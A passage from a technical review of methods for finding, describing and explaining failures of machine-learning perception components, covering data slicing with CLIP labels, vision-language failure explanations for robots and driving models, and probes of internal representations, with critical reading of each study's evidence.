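To estimate $p$ and $q$, people check a random sample of 60 images for each label, which takes far less work than labelling the whole dataset by hand. If $p+q-1$ is close to zero, the labels give almost no information about whether a hat is present, and the software discards the slice. Otherwise, it runs SliceLine on both the observed and the corrected error rates and merges the two lists. For pairs of conditions, it combines the accuracies of the separate labels instead of asking people to check each pair.

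The correction assumes that the component fails equally often on hats that CLIP recognised and hats that it missed, and equally often on images without hats whether or not CLIP reported one. This independence is doubtful because poor light or a hidden face can confuse both networks. If the hats that CLIP misses are also harder for the component, the corrected figure is too low. If CLIP mistakes a tall hairstyle for a hat and the component fails on the same hairstyle, the figure is too high. The full formula has extra terms for both effects, but the software omits them because estimating them would take too much manual labelling.

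### Celebrities in hats

CelebA, a collection of 202,599 portraits of celebrities, comes with attributes for each picture, such as whether the person wears a hat. Gannamaneni and colleagues could therefore compare their corrected error rates with the true ones. They tested a general image classifier that should have labeled every portrait "person" and did so for 94.4 percent of them. Its most common wrong labels included "artifact", apparently because it responded to a hat rather than the person wearing it.

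All seven of the top slices involved hats. The table shows four of them.

| Slice | Observed error | Corrected error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat, female | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| Hat, young | 34% | 54% | 50% |
| Hat, not smiling | 36% | 60% | 45% |
| Hat, no beard | 33% | 69% | 51% |

The observed rate was too low for all seven slices. The corrected rate was closer to the truth for five of them, equally far off for one (women and men without beards), and farther off for one (people who were not smiling). It was too high for six of the seven. The researchers consider overestimates safer than underestimates. That is fair when engineers are deciding what to investigate, but an inflated rate would distort a later calculation of risk.

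The correction also improved the ranking. With uncorrected labels, the top slice was people with hats and pale skin, but CLIP labels pale skin inaccurately. The corrected search discarded this slice, and the merged list of seven contained the six worst slices according to the true attributes. These six overlap heavily, so an engineer would probably treat them as one finding about hats, with women affected most.

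The same study ran DOMINO and Spotlight on these portraits. DOMINO's top slice contained 11,726 images and 64 percent of all misses. A single describable condition is unlikely to account for so many failures, so the slice is probably a mixture of several. Its automatic descriptions, such as "a photo of the vocalist person", do not help an engineer much. Spotlight's top slice was smaller and had an error rate of 92 percent, but it came without a description. A third method described its slice as people wearing hats, which is correct but incomplete.

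The researchers also measured how much each tool's top slice overlapped with the five worst slices according to the true attributes, and found little overlap. This comparison favours their own method because those five slices use the same dimensions it searches. If DOMINO or Spotlight had found a real weakness outside those five slices, the finding would have counted against it.

### Pedestrians on roads and railways

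The team then tested three networks that detect pedestrians, two on road scenes and one on railway scenes. They left out pedestrians that appeared very small, since distance would otherwise have dominated the results. The table gives the worst of the top five slices for each network. The last column shows how reliable CLIP's labels were. The labels for whether a pedestrian is partly hidden came from the BDD100k dataset instead.

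| Dataset | Average error | Worst slice | Corrected error | Labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100k (road) | 5.7% | Not blurred, partly hidden | 22.1% | Not blurred 48% |
| Cityscapes (road) | 1.5% | Adult, dark skin | 10.5% | Adult 99%, dark skin 55% |
| RailSem19 (railway) | 64.4% | Young, dark skin | 100% | Young 42%, dark skin 56% |

These results are much less certain than the ones for hats. In BDD100k, more than half of the pedestrians labelled "not blurred" were blurred. With 71 percent of the "blurred" labels correct, the divisor $p+q-1$ is only 0.19, so the correction multiplies any difference between the two groups by about five. The check covered only 60 images per label, so the divisor could easily be 0.10 or 0.28, which would make the factor ten or less than four. All of the top five slices for this network include "not blurred", but it would be odd if the network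 really did worse on sharp images.

The railway figure of 100 percent also looks like a product of the correction. The paper lists this slice as 46 points worse than the average of 64.4 percent, which would make it 110 percent. Apparently the formula returned this impossible value and the software cut it to 100.

For Cityscapes, the researchers included the training images because the dataset is small, so the average error of 1.5 percent may be lower than it would be on new streets. The finding about dark skin deserves a proper check because it concerns who is at risk of being hit. Nearly half of the "dark skin" labels were wrong. If CLIP tends to give that label to people in dim light, and the network also misses people in dim light, the independence assumption fails and the high error for this condition may be partly due to lighting. Human labels for a few hundred pedestrians would help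 separate the two explanations.

### Conditions that involve relations

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method developed at Apple that uses whole phrases, which can express conditions such as "bicycle partly hidden by a person". A list of separate dimensions cannot easily express this condition, because the labels "bicycle" and "partly hidden" do not record what hides the bicycle. A language model lists conditions that are likely to make the task difficult. A vision-language model also describes a sample of objects in the images, and the language model turns recurring features into more phrases.

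For each object and phrase, the vision-language model answers whether the phrase applies. The software converts the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no", $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$, into a number between 0 and 1:

$$c=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

If the phrase describes a real weakness, the component should fail more often on objects with higher $c$. The software sorts the objects by $c$, measures the trend in short overlapping stretches and keeps the phrase if the steepest rise exceeds a threshold. In one test, it kept "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" and rejected "very distant cars" because the trend was inconsistent.

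To evaluate GH-ESD, three researchers defined 42 conditions under which detection or segmentation networks fail, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to them. In the detection part, an average of 73 percent of the ten objects that GH-ESD ranked highest for a condition belonged to it, compared with 63 percent for HiBug2, an earlier tool that searches combinations of labels. GH-ESD produced 102 phrases, 74 percent of which corresponded to one of the researchers' conditions, while HiBug2 produced 3,666 combinations of labels, 36 percent of which did.

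The test was easier than real use in one respect, because the researchers replaced the networks' outputs with correct ones wherever an error fell outside the experts' conditions, which removed all unexplained failures from the data. The same language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, generated GH-ESD's phrases and judged whether a phrase corresponded to an expert's condition.

The phrases did help with repair. Training a detector further on all images with bicycles raised its average precision for bicycles, a standard detection score, from 27.2 to 28.6. Giving extra weight to images that matched "bicycle partially occluded by a person" raised it to 33.6.

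Engineers can also combine the two approaches. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a project with the car supplier Bosch, groups a detector's errors by the appearance of each object and its surroundings, then uses language models to describe each group. The surroundings can matter, as when a car detector mistook barrels in a motorcycle's sidecar for a car. An expert who suspects another condition can type it in and see how the detector performs on matching objects.

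### False alarms from searching many slices

A search through many slices will find some that look weak by chance. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a statistical test that raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time. With eight independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^8$, or 34 percent. If no slices were weak, such a test would still flag, on average, about eight of the 162 slices in the Fraunhofer search and about 183 of HiBug2's 3,666 combinations.

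Chance also exaggerates the error rate of whichever slice looks worst. Suppose an engineer divides the head-pose images into 40 slices of 50 images each, and the component has a true error rate of 10 percent on every slice. The worst slice will typically show an error rate of about 20 percent. If she reports that slice as a triggering condition, her colleagues will look for a cause that does not exist.

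Chung and colleagues' Slice Finder requires a slice to pass a significance test and to differ from the rest of the data by a meaningful amount. It also limits false alarms with a procedure called alpha-investing, which gives the search an allowance of error probability. Each test uses up some of the allowance, and each discovery restores some. *AutoSlicer* (2022) also tests each slice and ignores those below a minimum size. GH-ESD picks the steepest of many short trends, which can cover as few as five objects each, and this can cause false alarms. But Zhang and colleagues at Apple also tried a stricter test of the overall trend, corrected for the number of phrases, and it worked about as well.

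Sagadeeva and Boehm, by contrast, consider false discoveries unlikely with SliceLine because it reports only a few large slices, which people then inspect. Large slices do reduce the role of chance. The slice of women in hats has almost 3,000 images, so chance alone could hardly produce its 69 percent error rate. Inspection is a weaker safeguard, since participants in Johnson and colleagues' study found convincing descriptions for many slices that were not really weak. Large slices also do not protect against wrong labels, which caused most of the doubts about the pedestrian results.

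The simplest protection is to set some data aside. An engineer searches one part of the data for weak slices, writes down the conditions, and measures the error rate for those conditions on the other part. The second measurement is free of the exaggeration because its images weren't used to choose the slices. For a driver-monitoring camera, she should divide the data by driver and not by image. Otherwise, near-identical pictures of one person will end up in both parts, and the second measurement won't be an independent check. She also needs enough images of each condition in the second part, and images of rare conditions are hard to get.

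### Failures outside the ODD's terms

Some safety engineers doubt that searching along ODD dimensions is the right approach. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid point out that people write an ODD in terms of weather, roads and other road users, while a network receives arrays of numbers and may divide them up differently. For example, fog is difficult for a human driver but not necessarily for a network, and one object detector mistook street art on a building for a bus, which no human driver would do. They think relying too much on a human-centred ODD will lead to "false confidence" and leave safety problems undiscovered.

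The CelebA test partly supports this objection. The classifier missed about 11,300 of the portraits, and the largest of the top seven slices, people with hats who are not bald, accounts for only about 4,300 of those misses. The other six slices consist mostly of the same people. Another common wrong answer was "pompadour", a swept-up hairstyle, but the only hair attributes among the nine dimensions were beards, goatees and baldness, so the search could not have reported the hairstyle as a condition, however often it caused a failure.

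Still, "pompadour" is an ordinary word, and an engineer who looked at the remaining failures could add hairstyles to the list. Gannamaneni and colleagues accept that an ODD will always be incomplete and suggest that methods like DOMINO and Spotlight could complement theirs if they described their slices better. d'Eon and colleagues also recommend using Spotlight alongside checks on known groups, because nobody can anticipate every kind of input on which a network might fail. Engineers could first search along the ODD's dimensions, then count and cluster the failures that no weak slice accounts for.

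The objection is harder to answer for failures that share no property people can name. Ryan and McDermid propose examining the network to find out where it really works and using the result to plan safeguards, though they are unsure how feasible this is. Someone would also have to translate what the network represents into real-world terms, because engineers cannot estimate the exposure to a region of an embedding or tell a driver to avoid it.

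The experiments also don't show how common such failures are. The planted slices in DOMINO's tests and the experts' conditions for GH-ESD all came from human categories, so they could not have included a failure without a name. Engineers can still count these failures in the overall error rate on representative data and design the rest of the system to tolerate them.

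## Describing failures in words with vision-language models

The Fraunhofer team used a vision-language model to label images along dimensions engineers had chosen, so its search could find only conditions the engineers had listed. Larger models of this kind can also write free text. An engineer can show one a recording of a failure, ask what went wrong, and get an answer that names a condition nobody had listed and proposes a cause. The answer usually sounds reasonable whether or not it is true, so the engineer needs a way to check it.

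### From recordings to a list of failure modes

*Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, by a group at Stanford University, starts from recordings of robots or cars around the moment of a failure. Software first picks the frames, because a video contains many near-identical pictures and a model can take in only a limited number. It keeps the frame that shows the failure, then goes back in time to the nearest frame that differs enough from the last one it kept. It measures the similarity of frames $i$ and $j$ from their CLIP embeddings $\phi$:

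$$\mathrm{sim}(i,j)=\frac{\phi(i)\cdot\phi(j)}{\lVert\phi(i)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(j)\rVert}$$

A frame qualifies if this value is below a set threshold. The software repeats the step until it runs out of frames, then does the same forwards from the failure. A long, uneventful approach therefore adds few frames to the selection.

Next, the software gives the chosen frames to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and prompts it to summarise the scene and the robot's behaviour and to infer a plausible cause of the failure. OpenAI's o4-mini then groups all the written causes into failure modes, each with a name, a description and keywords. The grouping depends on how the prompt is worded, so the software tries several wordings and has o4-mini reconcile the resulting lists. Finally, o4-mini assigns each failure to the modes that fit it best and flags failures that fit none.

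HUDD and SAFE group images and leave an engineer to name the groups, whereas this method also names each group. But its later steps use only the texts, so they cannot correct the mistake if Gemini misreads a video.

### Agreement with experts

The researchers tested the method on RoboFail, a collection of kitchen-robot failures for which experts had already written the causes. A language model judged that the generated cause meant the same as the expert's for 76 percent of 100 simulated failures and 57 percent of 30 failures of a real robot arm. With so few real videos, the true rate could easily be 40 or 70 percent. Gemini also had the help of the robot's instructions and a list of the actions the robot had carried out.

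The choice of frames affected agreement, which was at most 69 percent in simulation and 43 percent on the real robot when the software took frames at fixed intervals. Similar wording was a poor sign of a correct cause. On the real failures, texts from another model, Cosmos-Reason1-7B, were closer to the experts' wording than Gemini's by a standard measure of text similarity, but they matched the experts' cause only 13 percent of the time.

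The experts had sorted the failures into eight modes. To compare the two lists, a language model scored the similarity $S_{ij}$ of each discovered mode $i$ to each expert mode $j$ between 0 and 1. With $L$ discovered modes, the researchers calculated

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8}\max_i S_{ij},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\max_j S_{ij}$$

The method recovered all eight expert modes (coverage of 1.0) with a precision of 0.92. Single lists averaged 0.90 for coverage and 0.82 for precision, which shows that reconciling them helped. In the last step, the method assigned each failure to a mode and reached an F1 score of 85.5 percent. F1 combines the share of its assignments that were correct with the share of correct assignments it found. Choosing the mode with the most similar embedding instead scored 32 percent.

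A list of failure modes can be complete even when a quarter of the described causes are wrong, because a mode appears on the list as long as some of its failures are described correctly. The wrong descriptions still distort the counts, so the share of failures under each mode is less reliable than the list. The grading is also less trustworthy because o4-mini both produced the list and scored it, but eight modes are few enough for a person to compare by hand.

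### What the lists are good for

Better evidence comes from a robot that navigates simulated offices by camera. The method sorted the robot's collisions into modes such as thin protruding objects, featureless walls and misjudged narrow gaps. The Stanford researchers then collected 40,000 extra training samples in parts of the building with these features. After retraining, the robot's failure rate fell from 46 to 18 percent, while the same number of samples collected evenly across the building reduced it only to 34 percent.

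Targeting therefore accounts for 16 of the 28 percentage points. This doesn't show that the written causes were right, because samples chosen from around the places where the robot had crashed, without any explanation of the crashes, might have helped as much. The researchers report no such comparison.

They also applied the method to 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses. The videos show cars driven by people, since no public collection of failures by self-driving cars was available. Modes such as rear-end collisions and unsafe lane changes therefore describe traffic and human error, and an engineer can't use them to learn about a particular ML component. The list closely matches a typology of crashes from the US Department of Transportation, but a language model's training data probably covers the common types of crash, so it could list many of them without the videos.

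The list of modes was somewhat useful for predicting crashes. The researchers asked a model to watch for an approaching crash in 200 further dashcam videos, and its F1 score rose from 54 to 71 percent when its instructions included the list. Its warnings came an average of 0.61 seconds before the crash, which is enough time for a car to start braking but hardly enough for a driver to react.

An entry such as "thin protruding objects" is a usable first draft of a triggering condition for hazard information. The percentage beside it is its share of recorded failures, so an engineer still has to find out how often the robot encounters such objects.

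### Ordering new training data

*CorrectAD* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses written descriptions of the causes of failures to decide what training data to make. The system works on planners, which are networks that turn camera video into a path for the car. It records a failure when the planned path would bring the car too close to a vehicle, pedestrian or barrier.

Experts described the causes of a sample of failures, and software grouped these into categories. For each new failure, GPT-4o receives the video with the planner's detections, predictions and path drawn on it, picks a category, and describes the cause in more detail. A language model turns this description into a request for data, and software finds training scenes whose captions match. A video generator called DriveSora makes new scenes from the captions and the layout of roads and vehicles in the matching scenes. Nobody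 has to label the new videos because the layout is known.

On nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, the system corrected 62.5 percent of the failures, and the collision rate fell by 39 percent. On a private collection, it corrected 49.8 percent, and the collision rate fell by 27 percent. Ma and colleagues also switched off the cause analysis and the generator, one at a time, for the nuScenes planner, whose collision rate was 0.31 percent before any retraining.

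| Extra training data | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Random copies of existing scenes | 0.35% |
| Generated scenes without cause analysis | 0.31% |
| Cause analysis without the generator | 0.29% |
| Generated scenes based on the cause analysis | 0.19% |

The combination did much better than either part alone. But all four collision rates are far below 1 percent on 150 test scenes, so the differences may come from only a few collisions. With a second planner, the collision rate fell only from 0.22 to 0.20 percent.

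GPT-4o chose the experts' category in about 92 percent of cases, but the experts could be wrong too. In one published example, the planned path leads to a collision in rain. The expert's explanation and both automatic ones give a slippery road as the cause. But Ma and colleagues detect failures by comparing positions along a planned path that no car drives, so tyre grip cannot affect the result. Poor visibility, which is also in two of the three explanations, is a possible cause. The request for rainy scenes may still have been a good one, because an explanation with the wrong cause can lead to useful data if it includes the right surroundings. But a safety analyst who copied "slippery road" into a hazard table would look for a remedy in the wrong part of the car.

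### Explanations for failures that did not happen

In *AUTHENTICATION*, Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025) generate test images for object detectors. They keep the picture of a car, truck or drone and have an image generator replace everything around it, following a prompt that describes conditions such as fog or low light. At each step, the software adjusts the image to increase the detector's loss. About 6.6 percent of the resulting images made the detector fail.

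The researchers then gave GPT-4o each image with a heatmap of the regions that influenced the detector's output. They asked what might have caused the detector to misclassify an object, miss one, or report one that was not there, and told GPT-4o to skip any question for which it saw no evidence. They withheld the detector's results so that GPT-4o would not tailor its answers to them.

When the detector had made no mistake on a car image, GPT-4o should have skipped all three questions, but it skipped only 17 percent of them. Since 99 percent of its captions for car images described the image and heatmap accurately, it was not misreading the pictures. Zarei and colleagues suggest telling the model which failure occurred. This would stop it from inventing failures, but a model that readily explains failures that never happened may also invent causes for real ones.

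The captions are also poor hazard information. A typical one describes the detector's attention as spread too widely over the background, and nobody can estimate how often that will happen on a road. The researchers learned more by looking at the images. They found that failures were more common in fog, in low contrast and among autumn leaves, and that the detector tended to mistake a car for a truck when part of the road was visible behind the car's roof.

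### Driving models that state their reasons

Some recent driving models, called vision-language-action models, write a reason before they plan a path, such as "slow down because the vehicle ahead is braking." If the stated reason were the real reason for the planned path, it would explain each failure.

*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested how such reasons change when the camera image gets worse. They ran NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1 on 1,996 recorded scenes, first with clean images and then with eight kinds of degradation. Dense fog changed the wording of the reason in 34 percent of scenes, darkness in 39 percent and the heaviest noise in 53 percent. Nearly all the changes involved a different action or object.

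When the reason changed, the path usually did too. The researchers measured the shift between the clean path, with points $p_t$, and the degraded path, with points $p'_t$, as

$$\Delta=\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{64}\lVert p_t-p'_t\rVert^2}$$

The combined shift across all 64 points averaged 21.8 metres when the reason changed and 4.1 metres when it stayed the same, a ratio of 5.3. Dividing by $\sqrt{64}=8$ gives a shift at a typical point of about 2.7 metres when the reason changed and half a metre when it did not.

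A changed reason might therefore serve as an alarm. It detected 65 percent of the shifts above 5 metres on this combined measure, and 83 percent of the alarms were correct. The alarm works less well in severe noise, where the path can shift a lot while the reason stays the same. A car on the road also has no clean image for comparison, so Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose comparing reasons from one moment to the next.

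The model's explanations showed no sign of doubt when images were degraded. In one noisy scene, the explanation changed from keeping a distance from the car ahead to staying in lane because nothing needed attention. An engineer who read the second explanation after a crash could tell that the model had lost track of the car ahead, but not that noise was the triggering condition.

Sometimes a model may hardly use the image. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) put yes-or-no driving questions to six small open vision-language models, using clear scenes and the same scenes with synthetic fog, rain or snow added. On average, the answers changed in 29 percent of cases, with a range of 13 to 39 percent across models. Some answers should stay the same in any weather, so the ideal rate is below 100 percent. Stronger evidence is that some models gave confident driving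 advice when the image was blank. All six also did better at night than in clear daylight, perhaps because "yes" is often the right answer to a question about headlights or slowing down in the dark.

### Changing the reason to see if the path changes

A model's reason for an action can match the action without influencing it if the model derives both separately from the image. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo et al., 2026), a study from Uber, tested this in a driving simulator by replacing the model's reason with different text and leaving everything else unchanged.

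The model ORION had seemed trustworthy because what it wrote about its planned speed usually matched how it drove. Nguyen and colleagues then took one of its own texts that had made it brake and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road. The distance the car planned to cover fell, as expected. But it fell just as much when the researchers shuffled the words into nonsense, and about twice as much when they replaced the text with the word "depicts" repeated. The effect evidently depended little on the text's meaning.

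The driving of Alpamayo 1.5, a later version of NVIDIA's model, matched its written intentions less often, but their meaning did affect how it drove. When the inserted text described a car ahead on the empty road, the model drove 20 metres less in about six seconds. When the text described the road as clear, the model hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials, although it always stopped without the inserted text. Even with this text, it stopped for a car that blocked the lane. A model's driving is easier to explain when its written reasons affect it, but a mistake in those reasons can then cause a crash.

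Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, found a weaker effect in recordings of real roads. They compared the effect of each change to the text with that of a harmless rewording, and expressed the difference as a share of the effect of blanking the cameras. When they changed the meaning of Alpamayo 1.5's reason, the difference in its path was 14 to 19 percent. The two studies are compatible, because the simulator's images were unfamiliar to the model and probably made it rely more on the text. Nguyen and colleagues regard their effects as upper limits.

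Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the model's planned path matched its stated direction. Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the stated side, left or right, in only 71 of 155 scenes, which is no better than chance. The path from AutoVLA, another driving model, did so in 187 of 202 scenes from a different dataset. The check uses only the end of the path, so it would miss a move to the right to pass a truck if the car then returned to its original line. This may explain some of Alpamayo's low score, as many of its stated moves are small nudges of this kind.

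Even when a model's stated reason influences the path, that reason may refer to the wrong thing in the scene. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on which elements of a scene affect the car's behaviour. An element counts if removing it from the last two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or direction. For example, a green light may count while a parked car beside the road does not. The best model answered 70.6 percent of the questions correctly, and four scored below chance, even though most questions required only a yes or no. Models that planned accurate paths did no better on these questions than others.

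Training can somewhat improve the reasons a model gives. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to check whether each step of a driving model's reasoning fits the scene, the step before and the final action, and rewarded the driving model for passing. Its reasons became more consistent, and it responded 1.6 times as strongly as a leading model to edited scenes with rare events. But Foutter and colleagues point out that a model can pass every such check and still choose its path by some other process. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) reports that asking models to consider what would have happened otherwise made them more cautious on accident scenes but did not help them pick out the causes.

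### Testing a written cause

As a remedy, researchers most often propose changing the supposed cause to see whether the failure goes away. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models, calls for such intervention tests. The Stanford researchers suggest causal checks, simulation and safety analyses such as STPA for the causes their method generates.

Image editing makes some of these tests possible on real recordings. Manalu and colleagues erased the object that a driving model had given as its reason, along with the object's shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. The new reasons no longer mentioned the object, which shows that the original reasons depended on it, but the new path did not always match the new reason. They had to discard edits that left traces, such as the red glow of a car's lights after the car was gone. Zarei and colleagues changed the colour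 of a car and the season in the background, and the detector still failed. They propose using such edits to test explanations. If a detector still misses a car after an edit has removed the yellow leaves, the leaves were not necessary for that failure.

Suppose a vision-language model generates the explanation that shadow over the eyes made the head-pose component output "straight" for a turned head. An engineer can brighten the eyes in the failed images and count how many the component now classifies correctly. She should also brighten a same-sized patch on the forehead, because any edit might change the output. Then she can darken the eyes in images that the component classified correctly. If that produces few new failures, the shadow is at most part of the cause.

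The invented head-pose failure occurs only when the head is turned and the eyes are in shadow. Removing the shadow would correct the component's output on every failed image, so that test alone would wrongly confirm "shadow over the eyes" as the whole triggering condition. With a simulator, she can vary the head angle and lamp position together and find that the component handles shadow well as long as the driver faces forwards.

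## Tracing failures to concepts inside the network

Suppose simulator tests confirm that the head-pose component outputs "straight" when the head is turned and the eyes are in shadow. The engineer now knows the triggering condition, but the network could have produced this wrong output in two ways. The shadow may have kept it from detecting the turn at all, or it may have detected the turn but given it too little weight in the final decision.

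The remedy depends on where the information about the turn is lost. Most image networks consist of an encoder, which converts the image into an embedding, and a decision layer, which converts the embedding into a class. If the embedding contains no information about the turn, retraining the decision layer cannot help. The engineer has to retrain the encoder on shadowed heads or, if the image itself lacks the information, add a light or another camera. If the embedding does contain the information, it may be enough to retrain only the decision layer, which usually has a tiny share of the parameters.

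To find out which case she has, she needs to know what the numbers inside the network stand for. Heatmaps show which neurons contributed to an output, but not what those neurons represent.

### Rules over neurons

Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, describe a tool that looks for patterns in neurons' outputs that go with correct or incorrect answers. It runs the network on a set of inputs, records the neurons' outputs at one layer, and fits a decision tree to the records. Each path through the tree that ends in only correct or only incorrect answers becomes a rule. A rule for incorrect answers has the form

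$$N_1(x)\le V_1\ \text{ and }\ N_2(x)>V_2\ \text{ and }\ \dots\ \Rightarrow\ \text{the answer for } x \text{ is wrong}$$

where $N_i(x)$ is the output of neuron $i$ for input $x$ and $V_i$ is a threshold.

In one test, the tool learned rules for predicting when CLIP would fail to tell cars from trucks. One rule predicts an error if neuron 139445 is at or below −1.788, neuron 100732 is above 0.415 and neuron 72927 is above −1.138. CLIP had misclassified all 21 training images that met these conditions. It misclassified only 4 of the 11 new images that met them, so the rule was right 36 percent of the time.

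The paper presents such rules as promising, but its percentages imply that CLIP misclassified about 33 percent of the test images, so the rule did little better than picking images at random. The rule for correct answers was right 67 percent of the time, which is the share of correct answers in the test set. This is probably because the layer supplies 263,168 numbers per image and the tree learned from only about 350 images. With so many numbers, some thresholds will separate right answers from wrong ones by chance.

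The tool did better on a small network that reads handwritten digits. A rule for the digit 5 made no mistakes on test images and covered 78 percent of the fives. Marabou, a program that searches for counterexamples, proved the rule in 15 seconds for the range of values that occurred in training. But the rule applies to the last layer, whose ten neurons hold the scores for the ten digits. It requires a score above 2,202.6 for 5 and a score below some lower limit for every other digit except 9, so it mostly restates that the network answers 5 when 5 scores highest. For a rule about the digit 2, taken from an earlier layer, Marabou could rule out only six of the nine other digits before it timed out.

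Engineers can use a reliable rule of this kind as an alarm during operation, and the tool has a command that tags each new output as correct, incorrect or uncertain. They could also count how often the pattern occurs in recorded driving. But the rule describes neurons, not things in the scene, so engineers can't tell from "neuron 139445 at or below −1.788" what to photograph for retraining or what conditions a driver should avoid. Gopinath and colleagues also describe how to learn rules for features of the scene instead of for right and wrong answers, which connects neurons to words.

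### Reading concepts through CLIP

CLIP can supply words without anyone having to label each image. Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, fit a map from another network's embeddings to CLIP's. If $f(x)$ is the network's embedding of image $x$ and $g(x)$ is CLIP's, they choose the matrix $M$ and the vector $d$ that minimise

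$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\lVert M f(x)+d-g(x)\rVert^2$$

over $n$ training images. They can then take any embedding from the network, map it, and measure how close it lies to CLIP's embedding of a phrase. The mapped embedding of a truck, for example, should be closer to "metallic" than to "ears".

The map can also help trace a failure to the encoder or the decision layer. The method considers only images that the network misclassified but CLIP classified correctly from the image itself. It classifies each image's mapped embedding by finding the closest class name. If the result is wrong, the embedding has probably lost the necessary information, and the method attributes the failure to the encoder. If the result is right, the embedding contained the information, and the method attributes the failure to the decision layer. When both parts are at fault, the failure counts as an encoder error, because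 changing the encoder requires retraining the decision layer anyway.

Hu and colleagues tested this method on ResNet-18, a common image network, with 5,000 test photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. The network misclassified 163 of them, and CLIP classified 145 of those correctly. The method assigned 61 of these failures to the encoder and 84 to the decision layer. In one encoder error, the mapped embedding of a ship was classified as "frog". In one decision-layer error, the mapped embedding of another ship was correctly classified as "ship", but the network output "dog".

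To check these assignments, the researchers damaged the network in known places by setting some of its weights at random.

| Location of the planted fault | Failures assigned to the encoder | Failures assigned to the decision layer | Share assigned correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout the encoder | 4,271 | 405 | 91% |
| Decision layer | 101 | 4,571 | 98% |
| One middle block of the encoder | 1,183 | 3,064 | 28% |

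The last row is a serious problem because an engineer who trusted the result would usually retrain the wrong part. The planted faults were also coarse. Each made the network fail on more than 4,000 of the 5,000 photographs, so the good scores in the first two rows may not carry over to a network that fails on 163.

The name "decision-layer error" also overstates the finding, which is only that a different way of reading the same embedding gives the right class. Two classifiers of similar accuracy will often disagree about borderline images, so some of the 84 embeddings may have been ambiguous and the decision layer may have misclassified them by chance. Retraining that layer and counting how many of the 84 failures disappear would settle this, but Hu and colleagues leave repairs to future work.

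The method can also show which concepts were missing. Eight of the misclassified trucks were encoder errors. For these, the expected order of concepts, such as "wheels" ahead of "tail", held much less often than for correctly classified trucks. The largest gaps, of 25 to 45 percentage points, mostly involved "wheels" and "text". With eight images, a gap of 25 points is about two trucks, so an engineer should treat these gaps as hints about what to test next.

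CLIP's own weaknesses also limit the method. The accuracy of the version used in the case study fell to 14.8 percent when brightness changed. CLIP can help explain why the head-pose component fails on a turned head in shadow only if CLIP can recognise one itself. The failures that the method has to leave out may therefore be the most important ones.

The paper also proposes detecting errors during operation by comparing the concepts in each new image with those of earlier correct and incorrect answers. The introduction gives a detection accuracy of about 80 percent, but the results table gives a total of 16 percent for misclassified images, far below each of the ten per-class figures in the same table. It is therefore unclear how useful the method is.

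Two members of the team have since made the map part of a larger proposal for aerospace, *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025). In it, a set of tools called REACT uses language models to turn English requirements into precise logical statements, and a second set, SemaLens, uses vision-language models to check perception networks against them. The requirements would supply the list of concepts, so engineers would not have to invent one for each network. SemaLens would also count the test images that show each condition in the operational design domain.

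The worked example is an experimental NASA rover that must follow a path until it reaches a traffic cone. CLIP scores each camera image for "on the path" and "cone", and a monitor reports when the sequence meets the requirement. Mavridou and colleagues call their work a research idea paper and report no new results on locating faults.

### Perceptual and cognitive failures in driving models

Engineers can also test for a concept directly if they have images labeled for whether it is present. They train a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers at one layer. If the probe can tell left from right on new images, the layer contains that information in an easily accessible form.

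In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) applied probes to five vision-language models small enough to run on a car's computer, one of them in two versions. They used the driving simulator CARLA to make images that differed only in one respect, such as which of a truck's blinkers was on. They then compared each model's answers with those of a probe on the model's last layer.

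The researchers call a failure perceptual if the last layer lacks the information, so that the model and the probe both do badly, and cognitive if the probe does well but the model still answers wrongly. The table gives results at a distance of five metres. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 percent.

| Question | Model | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
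| Which of the truck's blinkers is on? | InternVL3.5 | 50% | 99.9% |
| Which of the truck's blinkers is on? | Ovis2.5 | 100% | 100% |
| In which direction is the bicycle moving? | Ovis2.5 | 49% | 84% |
| In which direction is the pedestrian walking? | Qwen3-VL | 45% | 60.5% |

InternVL3.5 did no better than chance on the blinker question, although a probe could read the answer from its last layer with almost perfect accuracy. This is a clear cognitive failure, whereas the failure on the pedestrian's direction is mainly perceptual. DriveFusionQA, a model trained for driving, scored 50 percent on the blinker question while its probe scored 89 percent, so training on driving data had not solved the problem.

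The cause of the failure depends on the truck's distance. From about 20 metres, the models' vision encoders retained too little information about the blinkers for the later layers to recover. An engineer whose failure table has a single entry for "misreads truck's blinker" would therefore need two remedies, one for near trucks and one for distant ones.

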